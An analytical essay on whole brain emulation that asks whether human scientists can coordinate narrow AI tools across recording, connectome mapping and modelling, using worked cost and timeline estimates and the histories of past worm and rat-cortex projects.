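# Can human scientists coordinate many narrow AI tools in a brain emulation programme, or will the work pass to general agents?

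## A brain emulation programme and the work of joining its tools

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail, so that the model behaves like the original for the same reasons. The definition goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep it and distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can copy the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent an answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine what the diarist's brain is like. An emulation would either contain the trace of the memory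 or retrieve nothing. They count a model as "whole brain" once it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

Nobody has faithfully emulated any animal yet. Simplified models cover most of the neurons of a millimetre-long worm (about 300) and of the fruit fly (about 140,000). Researchers have modelled particular regions of the mouse brain, which has some 70 million neurons. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, was probably a few decades away.

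Some people want brain emulation sooner for the sake of AI safety. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a two-day meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, sets out their argument. AI built from scratch may reach human level before anyone knows how to make its aims safe. An emulation would start from a human brain and so, it is hoped, from human values, and having some emulations might reduce the danger from other AI. The plan only makes sense if human-level AI is not about to arrive, if a concerted effort can greatly speed up emulation, and if the rush creates no new risks or ethical problems. AI tools are the obvious way to speed up the work. Some people also worry that the neuroscience would help AI developers more than it helped safety, and the field has not settled that question.

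### Three capabilities, four kinds of tool

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording what a brain does, mapping its structure, and building a model that runs and has a body to control.

Researchers record neural activity in a living animal. Electrodes pushed into the tissue can time single spikes to the millisecond but reach only hundreds to a few thousand cells. Researchers can also engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. Filming is slower but reaches far more cells, up to a million neurons across the top of a mouse's cortex at two frames a second. With light-sensitive proteins, researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch what follows, which gives them evidence about causes, whereas passive recording gives only correlations. A programme fits its model to most of the recordings and sets aside the rest, the held-out activity,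 to test it.

To map a brain, technicians fix it chemically after the animal has died, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, image every section under an electron microscope and align the images into a volume. Segmentation software then traces each neuron's boundaries through the volume, and other software marks the synapses. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The tracing can go wrong by splitting one neuron into pieces or merging two into one. People then have to find and correct these errors, a job known as proofreading.

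Even a very low error rate can leave mistakes in most long axons. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, uses a rate of 0.001%, or one error in 100,000 steps, to explain this problem, which connectomics researchers call the tyranny of scale. An axon that runs straight through 4 millimetres of tissue crosses 100,000 sections if each is 40 nanometres thick. If tracing it through each section counts as one step, the axon will have one error on average, and if errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of having none.

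Electron microscopy also shows the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. How one neuron affects another depends largely on which transmitter the first releases and which receptors the second has at the synapse, and most connectomes lack that information. Expansion microscopy keeps molecular labels in place while swelling the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, but nobody has yet used it to map a whole mammalian brain at that resolution.

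To build the model, researchers choose equations for each neuron. In the simplest common version, the neuron adds up incoming current, leaks some of it away and fires at a threshold. More detailed versions track separate ion channels in separate parts of the cell. Researchers then connect the neurons according to the connectome, fit the parameters they could not measure, and compare the result with neural activity not used in the fitting or with the behaviour of a simulated body.

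Segmentation tools belong to mapping, and modelling tools belong to the last stage. Physiology inference, which means estimating how neurons and synapses behave from recordings, structure or molecular labels, draws on all three capabilities. A mouse programme needs it because Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable method of recording all 70 million neurons at once, so the programme must infer most cells' function from anatomy and chemistry. Lab automation covers the software and robots that run microscopes, slicing machines, stimulation lasers and the repeated rounds of staining and washing that molecular labelling needs. It serves both recording and mapping, and there seems to be plenty of room for it, since Schons notes that today's semi-automated electron microscopy pipelines run at under 5% of their microscopes' theoretical throughput.

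### What integration consists of

A hand-off is where one tool's or team's output becomes another's input. Integration is the work of making those outputs fit together, tracing faults across stages and deciding what the programme does next. It has three layers.

The technical layer is the most familiar. Files need compatible formats, images and recordings need a common coordinate system, and everyone needs to know which version of the data they have. Zanichelli and colleagues describe laboratories that process the same kind of recording in different ways and publish datasets without noting how they did it. Computational neuroscientists told them that the shortage of consistent, clean datasets was one of the main limits on their models. Even within one project, a connectome changes as proofreading continues, so a model fitted to last year's release may contain a neuron that this year's release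 has split in two. Error estimates also need to be kept with the data. A segmentation tool's confidence in a join and a physiology tool's range for a synapse's strength are different quantities, and someone has to use both to work out how far to trust the model.

The diagnostic layer is the work of finding which stage caused a fault, and the directive layer uses that diagnosis to choose the next experiment or dataset. Zanichelli and colleagues regard an emulation as a test of the whole chain of work because its failures show which measurements are most likely to improve the next model. A programme can lack the directive layer, as OpenWorm, a project to model the worm, did. Schons reports from an interview with its former leader that the project relied on other scientists' data and had no influence over what they collected next.

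Integration is different from doing one stage well. A new segmentation tool may halve the number of false merges but also renumber every cell, so that the list matching recorded cells to imaged ones now points to the wrong neurons. Integration is also different from approving results, because a laboratory head can approve or reject a dataset for release without knowing why the model fails. Ordinary administration, such as payroll, purchasing and booking the microscope, keeps a programme running, but it becomes integration only when it involves scientific content, as when someone chooses Tuesday's sample because it is the one most likely to explain last week's failure.

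### A mouse circuit that fails its test

In this invented example, a team models a circuit in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The scale is real. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a volume of this size, then imaged it and found roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In the example, a mouse on a treadmill watches films while a microscope records its neurons. The team then fixes, slices and images the same tissue, traces the cells, and matches each recorded neuron to the same neuron in the images, a step called co-registration. It estimates the strength of the synapses and fits a model. The model does well on the films used for fitting, but on the held-out films one group of its cells responds too weakly.

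| Hand-off | What passes across | What the sending tool can report |
|---|---|---|
| Recording equipment to activity extraction | Films of glowing cells, with logs of the stimulus and of running | Lost frames, drift, poor focus |
| Activity extraction to co-registration | A position and an activity trace for each recorded cell | How noisy each trace is |
| Slicing and imaging to segmentation | An aligned stack of images | Missing sections, badly aligned pairs |
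| Segmentation and proofreading to co-registration, physiology inference and modelling | Traced neurons and their synapses | Confidence in each join; which axons people have checked |
| Molecular labelling to physiology inference | Positions of the proteins that the team chose to stain | Staining quality for those proteins |
| Co-registration to modelling | Pairs of recorded and imaged cells | The distance left between paired cells |
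| Physiology inference to modelling | A strength for each synapse | A range of uncertainty, valid for tissue like its training data |
| Modelling to whoever plans the next experiment | Predictions and a score | Error by cell, moment and film |

All of these reports can look fine while the model fails. Suppose the cause is a false merge. Modellers often set a connection's strength by multiplying its synapse count by a scaling factor fitted for each pair of cell types, as Lappalainen and colleagues did in their 2024 model of the fly's visual system. Suppose ten cells each receive 10 synapses from a certain type of neuron, but a false merge makes the tenth appear to receive 60. The map now shows 150 synapses where the tissue has 100. If inputs simply add up, a fit that gets the group's total activity right will set the factor a third too low. The nine correctly traced cells will then come out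 a third too weak, so most of the cells that fail the test will have nothing wrong with them. The segmentation tool may well have flagged the bad join as doubtful, along with thousands of others, but it had no basis for ranking that join first because the model's errors are not among its inputs.

A wrong co-registration looks different. The voxels of a typical recording in mouse cortex are about 15 micrometres deep, roughly the width of a cell body, so two cells lying one above the other are easy to confuse. If the team has swapped them, the model may predict both correctly and still score badly on both, because the test compares each prediction with the other cell's recording. The matching software gives the average distance between paired cells, which one swap hardly changes. The team can check for a swap by comparing each failing cell's prediction with the recordings of all its neighbours.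 This requires predictions, recordings and cell positions, which come from three separate tools.

The synapse strengths may be at fault instead. Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in mouse somatosensory cortex, the part that handles touch. A physiology tool might apply the same relation in visual cortex, but Schons says it is unclear how well such relations carry over between regions, individuals or species. If this one carries over badly, a class of connections comes out too weak, which is close to what the false merge produced. No one can tell the two errors apart from the model's score alone. Someone has to notice that with a false merge one cell is far too strong while its nine neighbours are slightly weak, and then go back to the images.

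A missing molecular label is the hardest of the four to catch. Suppose the weak cells carry a receptor for a substance that the brain releases when the mouse runs, and this substance makes the cells more responsive, but the team never stained for the receptor. The tracing, the matching and the measured synapse sizes are all correct, and no tool can put an error bar on a variable that it never received. The clue is that the failures cluster in the minutes when the mouse was running. The running log came in at the first hand-off, but to use it someone has to think to compare it with the model's errors and also know what the staining left out.

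Refitting the model often improves its score, but it can leave the original error in place. Many different sets of parameters reproduce the same recorded activity, so a fitting tool can compensate for a false merge or an absent receptor by changing parameters that were correct. A model that passes one test can also fail another. The Allen Institute's model of a column of mouse visual cortex, published in 2020, was checked against recordings of firing rates and of preferences for the direction of movement, and other experiments later supported predictions that its builders drew from it. In 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues compared it with a different measure, the pattern of electrical currents across the cortex, and found a mismatch. They improved the fit by adjusting connection weights and by adding feedback connections that the model had left out, so missing wiring is a fifth kind of cause.

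The next step depends on the diagnosis, and some steps take far more work than others. Comparing predictions with neighbouring cells takes only computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading the local axon of one pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron and among the hardest to trace, takes about 40 hours of human work. They also cite a new AI system, PATHFINDER, whose developers claim an 84-fold gain in proofreading throughput on high-quality images. Measuring synapse strengths directly requires delicate electrode work on fresh slices from other animals. Getting data on the missing receptor may require recording, staining and mapping a new mouse from the beginning, because mapping destroys the brain. A sensible team would start with the comparisons and leave the new mouse until last, but it can only do so if someone knows what each stage can and cannot redo.

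Software might be able to do part of the diagnosis. At the Foresight Institute workshop, Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome called for a fully differentiable pipeline, in which calculus can be used to trace an error in the final output back through every earlier stage, as in training a neural network. That would probably help with the synapse strengths, which are continuous numbers. It suits merges less well, because a merge is a yes-or-no decision, and it cannot trace an error to the unstained receptor, which is not in the pipeline. Where several changes would each reduce the error, the method also cannot determine which of them is true of the mouse. At the same workshop, Randall Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation wanted repeated testing, starting with simulated circuits, and limits on cumulative errors. A team knows the right answer for a simulated circuit, so it can plant a false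 merge and see what symptom it produces.

### Narrow tools, services and agents

A narrow tool is an AI system built for one bounded kind of task. Segmentation software is a narrow tool however accurate it becomes. An AI service, as the researcher Eric Drexler uses the term, delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A general agent plans and acts over many steps and many kinds of task, and it chooses and uses tools itself. These categories overlap somewhat, because "service" describes the terms of an assignment and "agent" describes how the system carries it out.

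An AI fault-finder for the mouse circuit would be a borderline case between a service and a general agent. Suppose a team gives a system the failed model, read access to the data from every stage and one day of computing, and asks for a ranked list of likely causes. The system would have to plan, call the segmentation and fitting tools, and move between different kinds of problem, much as an agent does. But it would still be a service by Drexler's definition, because it returns one list the next day and stops, and a person decides what to do about it. Now suppose the team also lets it book the microscope, order the staining and carry on until the model passes. Even with no change to its software, the system would then be a general agent, and both the diagnostic and directive layers would have passed to it.

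Better narrow tools will produce more maps, more models and more failed tests, each of which needs this sort of work. Can people do it fast enough for the tools to bring brain emulation forward by decades? And will the pressure to go faster lead them to hand the work to general agents?

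## How many years faster tools could save

Most published estimates are for mapping the wiring of one mouse brain, which is only part of an emulation. A few people have given dates for a working emulation of a mouse or a human.

### Mapping a mouse brain

The usual starting point is *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for a full mouse connectome published in 2023 by the British medical charity Wellcome. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), twenty electron microscopes would run side by side for about five years and produce about 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200–300 million. Correcting the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

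Nearly all of the money goes on labour. Wellcome estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, and said that this had to come down. At 2,000 working hours a year, that allows just under three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. This may be optimistic, because proofreading the local axon of one large cortical cell can take 40 hours. Many of a mouse's neurons are much smaller, but an average of ten hours would bring the total to 350,000 person-years. In *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, UKRI puts the proofreading of the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons at 33 person-years, or about 28 minutes each.

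Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, splits Wellcome's costs into stages. Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops brain-mapping methods. He has $300 million for five years of imaging, $400 million a year for two years of aligning and segmenting the images, and $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years of proofreading. (The proofreading figures don't quite agree with each other. He gives the total as $7–21 billion, but $2 billion a year for that long comes to $14–30 billion.)

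If new software made proofreading free, imaging and segmentation would still cost $1.1 billion by Payne's figures, so the total would fall by a factor of between 7 and 20. Payne predicts a 100-fold fall, which would also require microscopes at a tenth of the cost and segmentation that is 10 to 100 times cheaper. Those two changes would cut the remaining $1.1 billion to between $38 million and $110 million.

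Payne expected in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be ready in five years. E11 Bio's method makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which works as a barcode. Stained neurons then appear in different colours, so software can tell neighbours apart and catch many of its own tracing errors. The method had been tested only in a pilot study on part of the mouse hippocampus, and Payne's schedule required imaged volume to grow roughly tenfold every year, or 100,000-fold over five years.

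Schons estimates that mapping the mouse connectome would take about five years and $100 million, using expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and the AI proofreading system PATHFINDER. His estimate isn't independent of Payne's, since it relies on the same barcodes and he thanks Payne among his advisers.

PATHFINDER alone would not be enough to map a mouse connectome for $100 million. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would reduce Wellcome's 100,000 person-years to 1,250. Wellcome's figures imply a cost of at least $70,000 per person-year, so the remaining proofreading would cost about $88 million and leave almost nothing for microscopes. Later in the essay, Schons assumes that proofreading is almost fully automatic and estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and later ones tens of millions. $100 million therefore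 looks like the low end of his range for the first connectome.

It would also be a large improvement on past work. The New York Times (2025) reported that MICrONS, which mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, began in 2016 as a $100 million American government effort. A whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), so the new methods would have to cover about 500 times as much tissue for the same money.

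On paper, better tools have cut the time needed to map the mouse connectome by 12 years, from 17 to five. Wellcome allowed five years for imaging alone, so almost all of the saving comes from removing the human proofreaders. Public plans are more cautious. John Ngai, the director of the US government's BRAIN Initiative, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that a whole mouse brain would take "a decade or two" with the technology available then. Schons notes that a programme the National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

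### Dates for a working emulation

A brain map still has to be turned into a working model. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a first human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He gives these estimates wide error bars. Costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten more years, and the human could take 20 to 50 more, possibly arriving as late as the 2090s.

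Even the central figure for humans depends on costs falling further. Schons extrapolates from the mouse that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, which is more than the tens of billions he allows for the whole emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that mapping a neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986 and projects that the cost will fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1 each, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $86 billion to map. Robert McIntyre was far more hopeful at the Foresight Institute workshop in 2023, where he proposed that a team could scan a human brain, including every synapse, within a year for less than $100 million.

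Schons assumes that AI will soon do most of the proofreading and that programmes will have to do without recordings of every neuron in a mammal's brain. In his earlier guide, he wrote that whole-brain recording in mice might not come until late this century, if at all. Only a few hundred researchers now work on emulation, and he thinks success depends on a concerted effort to turn their scattered work into an industrial process. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit the speed of much of the work, and people need years of hands-on training to do it.

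Anders Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios. Each had separate dates for sufficiently powerful computers, a scanner that could handle a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model. Emulation arrived on the latest of those dates. Of the scenarios in which emulation arrived at all, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Sandberg advised taking these predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the inputs were largely his own guesses.

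Under his rule, speeding up one ingredient only helps if it would have come last. Scanning came last in 8% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and computers in 56%, so a better scanner usually made no difference. Computers probably matter less now than Sandberg assumed. Schons thinks about 20,000 graphics processors could run a very simple model of a human brain, though slowly, and that getting the data to set its parameters is the harder problem. That makes scanning and neuroscience more likely to come last, and AI tools could speed up both.

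Even if AI could already do all the thinking, emulation would still have to wait for cells and tissue. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how synapses change, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks of chemistry. A careful programme would also test its whole method on a mouse before using it on a human brain, since scanning destroys the tissue. According to one rough estimate from 2026, these steps would take about six months at best, with some $10 billion of equipment and no failed attempts, and more likely over a year.

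None of these estimates includes integration as a separate item. Payne's breakdown has entries for imaging, for alignment and segmentation, and for proofreading. In Sandberg's model, the emulation exists as soon as the last ingredient does, so fitting the ingredients together takes no time. Schons gives the need for "deep integration across disciplines" as one reason for caution, but doesn't estimate the years or dollars it would take. The six-month figure leaves out integration because it rests on the assumption that AI can do it almost instantly.

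### What the slow parts do to the total

Faster tools can't shorten the parts of a brain emulation programme that don't use them. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer, and engineers call it Amdahl's law.

Let *T* be the number of years that the programme would take without the new tools. A share *p* of that time goes on waiting for physical processes, such as animals growing up or tissue soaking in stain. A share *h*, the integration share, goes on waiting for people to do integration work. The tools make the rest of the work, 1 − *p* − *h*, faster by a factor *s*. Since faster tools may also create more integration work, *h* needs a multiplier *g*, which is 1 if the amount of integration work stays the same. The new duration is:

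*T* × [*p* + *gh* + (1 − *p* − *h*)/*s*]

A hypothetical 45-year programme starting in 2026 would finish in 2071, between Sandberg's median date and his upper quartile. Assume that a fifth of that time is physical waiting, and that tools make all the work except integration ten times faster. If integration takes a tenth of the original 45 years, 9 years of waiting and 4.5 years of integration remain, and the other 31.5 years shrink to about 3.2, for a total of 16.7 years. If integration takes four-tenths, 9 years of waiting and 18 years of integration remain, and the other 18 years shrink to 1.8, for a total of 28.8 years.

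If integration also becomes ten times faster, perhaps because the programme hands it to general agents, both programmes take 12.6 years. The table shows these results, along with the results if faster tools create 50% more integration work.

| Integration share, *h* | Growth in integration work, *g* | Years with faster tools only | Years with integration ten times faster too | Years gained by speeding up integration |
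|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 16.7 | 12.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 28.8 | 12.6 | 16.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 18.9 | 12.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 37.8 | 13.5 | 24.3 |

When the integration share is small, narrow tools save 28 of the 45 years while people keep doing the integration, and speeding up integration as well saves only about four more. When the share is large and integration work grows, the same tools save about seven years, and more than three times as many years depend on who does the integration. For the tools alone to save 20 years, the integration share must be below about 0.31 if integration work stays the same, or below about 0.20 if it grows by half.

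Making the tools more than ten times faster would save little additional time. Even infinitely fast tools would save only 3.2 years more than tenfold tools in the programme with the small integration share, and 1.8 years more in the one with the large share. Growth in integration work can also cancel the time saved. If integration starts at four-tenths of the time, tenfold tools save nothing once integration work has grown by 90%, whereas if it starts at a tenth, the work would have to grow more than sevenfold.

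The formula also gives a reason to expect pressure to hand integration over to general agents. In the example with the large share, integration takes 40% of the original programme's time but 63% once the tools have shortened everything else. In the example with the small share, it rises from 10% to 27%. The people doing this work become a much more visible source of delay, even though they are no slower than before. The number of years that faster integration would save doesn't depend on the physical waiting. If *p* were close to zero instead of a fifth, both programmes would be shorter, but making integration ten times faster would still save 16 years in the large-share example and 4 in the small-share one.

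Nobody has measured *h* for a brain emulation programme. The values 0.1 and 0.4 are guesses, chosen to show how much depends on its value. People in the field disagree about what holds emulation back. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names the shortage of experimental data as the main barrier, whereas Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, thinks the bottleneck is now building and validating working models from the data. Past projects mostly support the first view. But even if Carboncopies is right, model building is partly a job for tools, so we still wouldn't know how much of the delay is integration.

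A programme could measure its own integration share fairly easily by logging when a microscope, computing cluster or team is idle, and whether it is waiting for a chemical step, for a tool to finish or for someone to work out what went wrong. After a year or two, the log would give a rough value of *h* for that programme, though perhaps not for a larger one.

Schons already assumes that AI will do most of the proofreading when he dates human emulation to 20-odd years from now. Using those years as *T* and dividing most of them by ten would therefore count the same tools twice. Sandberg's dates are a safer starting point because his model has no separate allowance for AI research tools, but they rest on guesses from 2014.

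### How integration work grows

Integration work can grow because there are more tools to join, or because the tools turn up more faults.

If every tool exchanges data directly with every other, *n* tools need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Four tools need 6 links, 8 need 28 and 20 need 190. Each link may need its own code for converting files, and a change to one tool can break all its links. If the programme adopts one shared format instead, each tool needs only one adapter, so 20 tools need 20 adapters. Adding a twenty-first tool then requires one more adapter instead of 20 more links.

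Real programmes need far fewer links than the larger number, because most tools never exchange files. The mouse circuit described earlier has eight stages, from the recording equipment to the model, and data passes directly between only nine of the 28 possible pairs. A shared format would save little there, because it would replace nine links with eight adapters. It starts to matter when researchers want to swap tools often or add many new kinds of data. Schons thinks an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels, whereas E11 Bio's method now records a little over 20 separate channels.

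A shared format also does little to help find the cause of a fault. The clues to the missing receptor were in the running log and the list of stained proteins, and the stages that produce those records send no files directly to the model. A fault can come from any combination of stages, including pairs that never exchange data, so the number of combinations to check may grow much faster than the number of adapters.

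The other kind of growth comes from volume. Suppose a team can clear an average of 10 faults a week, working on one at a time. New faults arrive at random, and some take longer to fix than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from a fault's arrival to its repair is one week divided by the difference between the team's weekly capacity and the number of faults that arrive each week.

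| Faults arriving each week | Average time to clear a fault | Average number of open faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

In every row, the repair itself takes a tenth of a week on average, or half a working day, and the rest of the time is waiting. The team in the last row is only about twice as busy as the team in the first, but its faults take 50 times as long to clear because it has almost no spare time to recover from a bad week. If its tools then produce slightly more data with the same rate of faults per unit of data, so that 10 or more faults arrive each week, the backlog grows without limit.

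This queue is only a rough model. The 10-week figure is a long-run average, and a team that started with no backlog would take years to reach it. A sensible team would also fix the most damaging faults first and ignore trivial ones, so a long list of open faults need not hold up the programme. But the example shows how integration could seem under control for years and then become the main delay after a fairly small improvement in the tools.

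Large datasets can also make each fault harder to trace. Payne points out that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so he wants software to compress them as they arrive and keep only a smaller representation. If the model later fails and someone suspects a false merge, the original images may no longer exist, and the team would have to judge the join from that representation.

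### Overlap, hiring and cleaner tools

Stages overlap in practice, although the formula adds up its parts as if a programme did one thing at a time. By Payne's figures, the stages of Wellcome's plan would take 14 to 22 years if done one after another, so an upper limit of 17 years implies some overlap. People can fix formats and trace faults in the early data while the microscopes are still running. Integration done this way doesn't add to *h*, which counts only the time the programme spends waiting.

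This objection is right about slow programmes but may not hold for fast ones. Suppose four years of integration run alongside five years of imaging. The programme never waits for integration, so *h* is zero and the formula gives no reason to worry. If new microscopes cut imaging to six months and integration still takes four years, the programme waits three and a half years for it. A value of *h* measured with today's slow tools could therefore be too low for a programme with fast ones. A more accurate model would follow the longest chain of steps that depend on each other, which can change when a step gets faster.

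A programme can also save time by hiring more people to do the integration. In the example with the large integration share, doubling the number of integrators would cut the total from 28.8 years to 19.8 if the work divided perfectly between them. A little extra capacity helps most when the team is close to its limit. In the queue example, with 9.9 faults arriving a week, a team that could clear 11 a week instead of 10 would cut the average time from a fault's arrival to its clearance from 10 weeks to less than one.

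A programme could probably afford many integrators. Even at $210,000 per person-year, the highest rate that Wellcome's figures imply, 100 integrators would cost $21 million a year. Over ten years, that is about a fifth of Schons's budget for a mouse emulation, and a small part of the tens of billions he expects a human one to cost. Dividing the work among them would be harder. Ten people can proofread ten neurons at once, but ten people looking for the cause of one failed test have to share what they find, and researchers have measured the time this takes in other kinds of team. Some decisions also have to be made in order, because researchers can't sensibly choose the next mouse until they know why the last model failed.

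Better tools may pass on fewer faults, which would make *g* less than 1. If integration work halved, the programme with the large share would again take 19.8 years, and the one with the small share 14.4. Whether integration work falls depends on how fast the fault rate drops relative to the growth in data. For example, a whole mouse brain has about 500 times the volume of the largest piece anyone has mapped so far. If proofreading software cuts the human corrections needed for each piece of that size to one-eightieth, the whole brain will still need about six times as many corrections as that piece did.

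Integration might scale better than proofreading, because a team investigates failed tests rather than individual cubic millimetres. One repair to a conversion script can fix a million files. But software will probably remove the obvious errors first, and the remaining faults may, like the missing receptor, pass every check within their own stage. So *g* seems about as likely to be below 1 as above it. The answer may differ between the technical layer of integration, where shared formats and automatic checks should help a lot, and the diagnostic layer, where they help less.

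The small size of the field could also be an advantage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even including related areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. A group of thirty people who know each other can settle many problems in conversation and may need very little formal integration. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want more focused research organisations, which are non-profits set up to build one tool or dataset, and more specialised start-ups, both with long-term funding, to do the large coordinated projects that academic laboratories find difficult.

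But a mouse or human programme would soon outgrow a group of that size. Wellcome's 100,000 person-years of proofreading would take all 5,000 people 20 years, even if they did nothing else. AI tools can remove most of that labour, and the project probably can't happen unless they do. The programme would still need people who understand several stages well enough to find faults that span them. To get 100 such people, it would have to recruit a fifth of everyone now dedicated to emulation, or train newcomers for years before they were much use.

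## What past brain-mapping and brain-simulation projects show

Past projects can't provide a value for the integration share, but their dates give some idea of what delayed them. The most useful interval is from the year the parts existed to the year someone had a result from combining them. Integration took at most this long, because the interval also includes any years when nobody was trying, when a part proved inadequate, or when a finished paper was waiting for review.

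### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has the longest gap between mapping a nervous system and emulating it. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They had tried to trace the neurons on a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, but it was inadequate, so they used coloured pens on printed images. Forty years later, researchers still don't accept any emulation of the worm.

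Several groups have tried to simulate the worm, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk by a researcher who is building a worm simulation. Two physicists modelled the worm's crawling in 1991. In the late 1990s, one team in Oregon and another in Japan published plans for models that would use White's connectome, but neither team carried out its plan. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control movement. The simulated worm reacted to a poke on the head but did little else. Nobody had measured the electrical properties of the worm's neurons, so the group used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction.

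OpenWorm began in 2011 as a loose network of academics trying to model the entire worm. At about the same time David Dalrymple, then at MIT, started Nemaload, a project to stimulate a living worm's neurons with light thousands of times and record the responses. He wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned Nemaload in 2012. According to the Asterisk essay, OpenWorm has made no substantial progress towards a whole-brain simulation in the past ten years.

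According to the essay, the modelling projects stalled because they lacked data. For decades, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by attaching an electrode to it by hand, and a skilled researcher could manage about three neurons at once. Sensitive enough fluorescent sensors and fast enough microscopes only arrived between about 2013 and 2015, after the projects had stalled.

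Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, gave more weight to organisation. In a 2021 interview that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, he said that worm research needed its own version of the Allen Institute to bring different specialists together. Many groups study the worm, but none has all the expertise that a full simulation requires. Zanichelli and colleagues blame both immature technology and "a critical lack of vertical integration", meaning that no single organisation covered the work from measurement to model.

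The biological evidence mostly supports the explanation that data were lacking. White's 1986 connectome combined pieces of five animals, including a larva and a male, and later studies found that 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Even if a team had joined White's connectome perfectly to a model body, the model would have sent many signals along the wrong routes.

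However, some of the delays in simulating the worm do seem to come from the difficulty of integrating the parts. OpenWorm's simulated nervous system sent commands to its simulated body but received no feedback, so the worm couldn't respond to its own movements. A Chinese model called BAAIWorm added that feedback in 2024, 13 years after OpenWorm began, using several of OpenWorm's components. It includes 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, and its simulated worm can zigzag towards a chemical.

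Neuropeptides, a large class of signalling chemicals, are a less clear case. In 2023 Beets and colleagues published 461 pairings between the worm's neuropeptides and the receptors they act on. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues found that no worm simulation included neuropeptides. Modellers may have failed to use available data, or they may still have lacked the necessary measurements, since a list of pairings doesn't include how far each chemical spreads or how long its effect lasts.

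### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project had much of what the worm modellers lacked. It started in Switzerland in 2005 and had its own modellers, software and supercomputer. Its most recent large model, published in 2024, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and represents 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex.

The modellers had no connectome of the young rat's touch cortex, so they filled the simulated volume with computer-generated neurons, connected them wherever their branches came close enough, and then removed connections until the density of synapses matched experiments. Where they had no data for young rats, they used data from mice or adult rats, and they extended measurements from two parts of the touch cortex to the rest of it. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this made the wiring realistic only in a statistical sense.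 The model's activity resembled recordings from real animals, but many different sets of parameters could have produced the same resemblance.

Blue Brain is therefore evidence against integration being the main obstacle. Almost 20 years of centrally managed work on fitting data together couldn't make up for a connectome that nobody had measured. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a differently managed project might have spent some of those years getting better data.

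In 2013 Markram secured about €1 billion from the European Union for the Human Brain Project, which took over some of Blue Brain's goals and involved more than a hundred institutions. A dispute soon began over who should decide what the project did. In July 2014, neuroscientists published an open letter to the European Commission, which hundreds eventually signed, criticising the project's management and its decision to drop cognitive neuroscience from its core programme. A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, agreed with much of the criticism in March 2015 and recommended a new governance system that would bring cognitive neuroscience back in.

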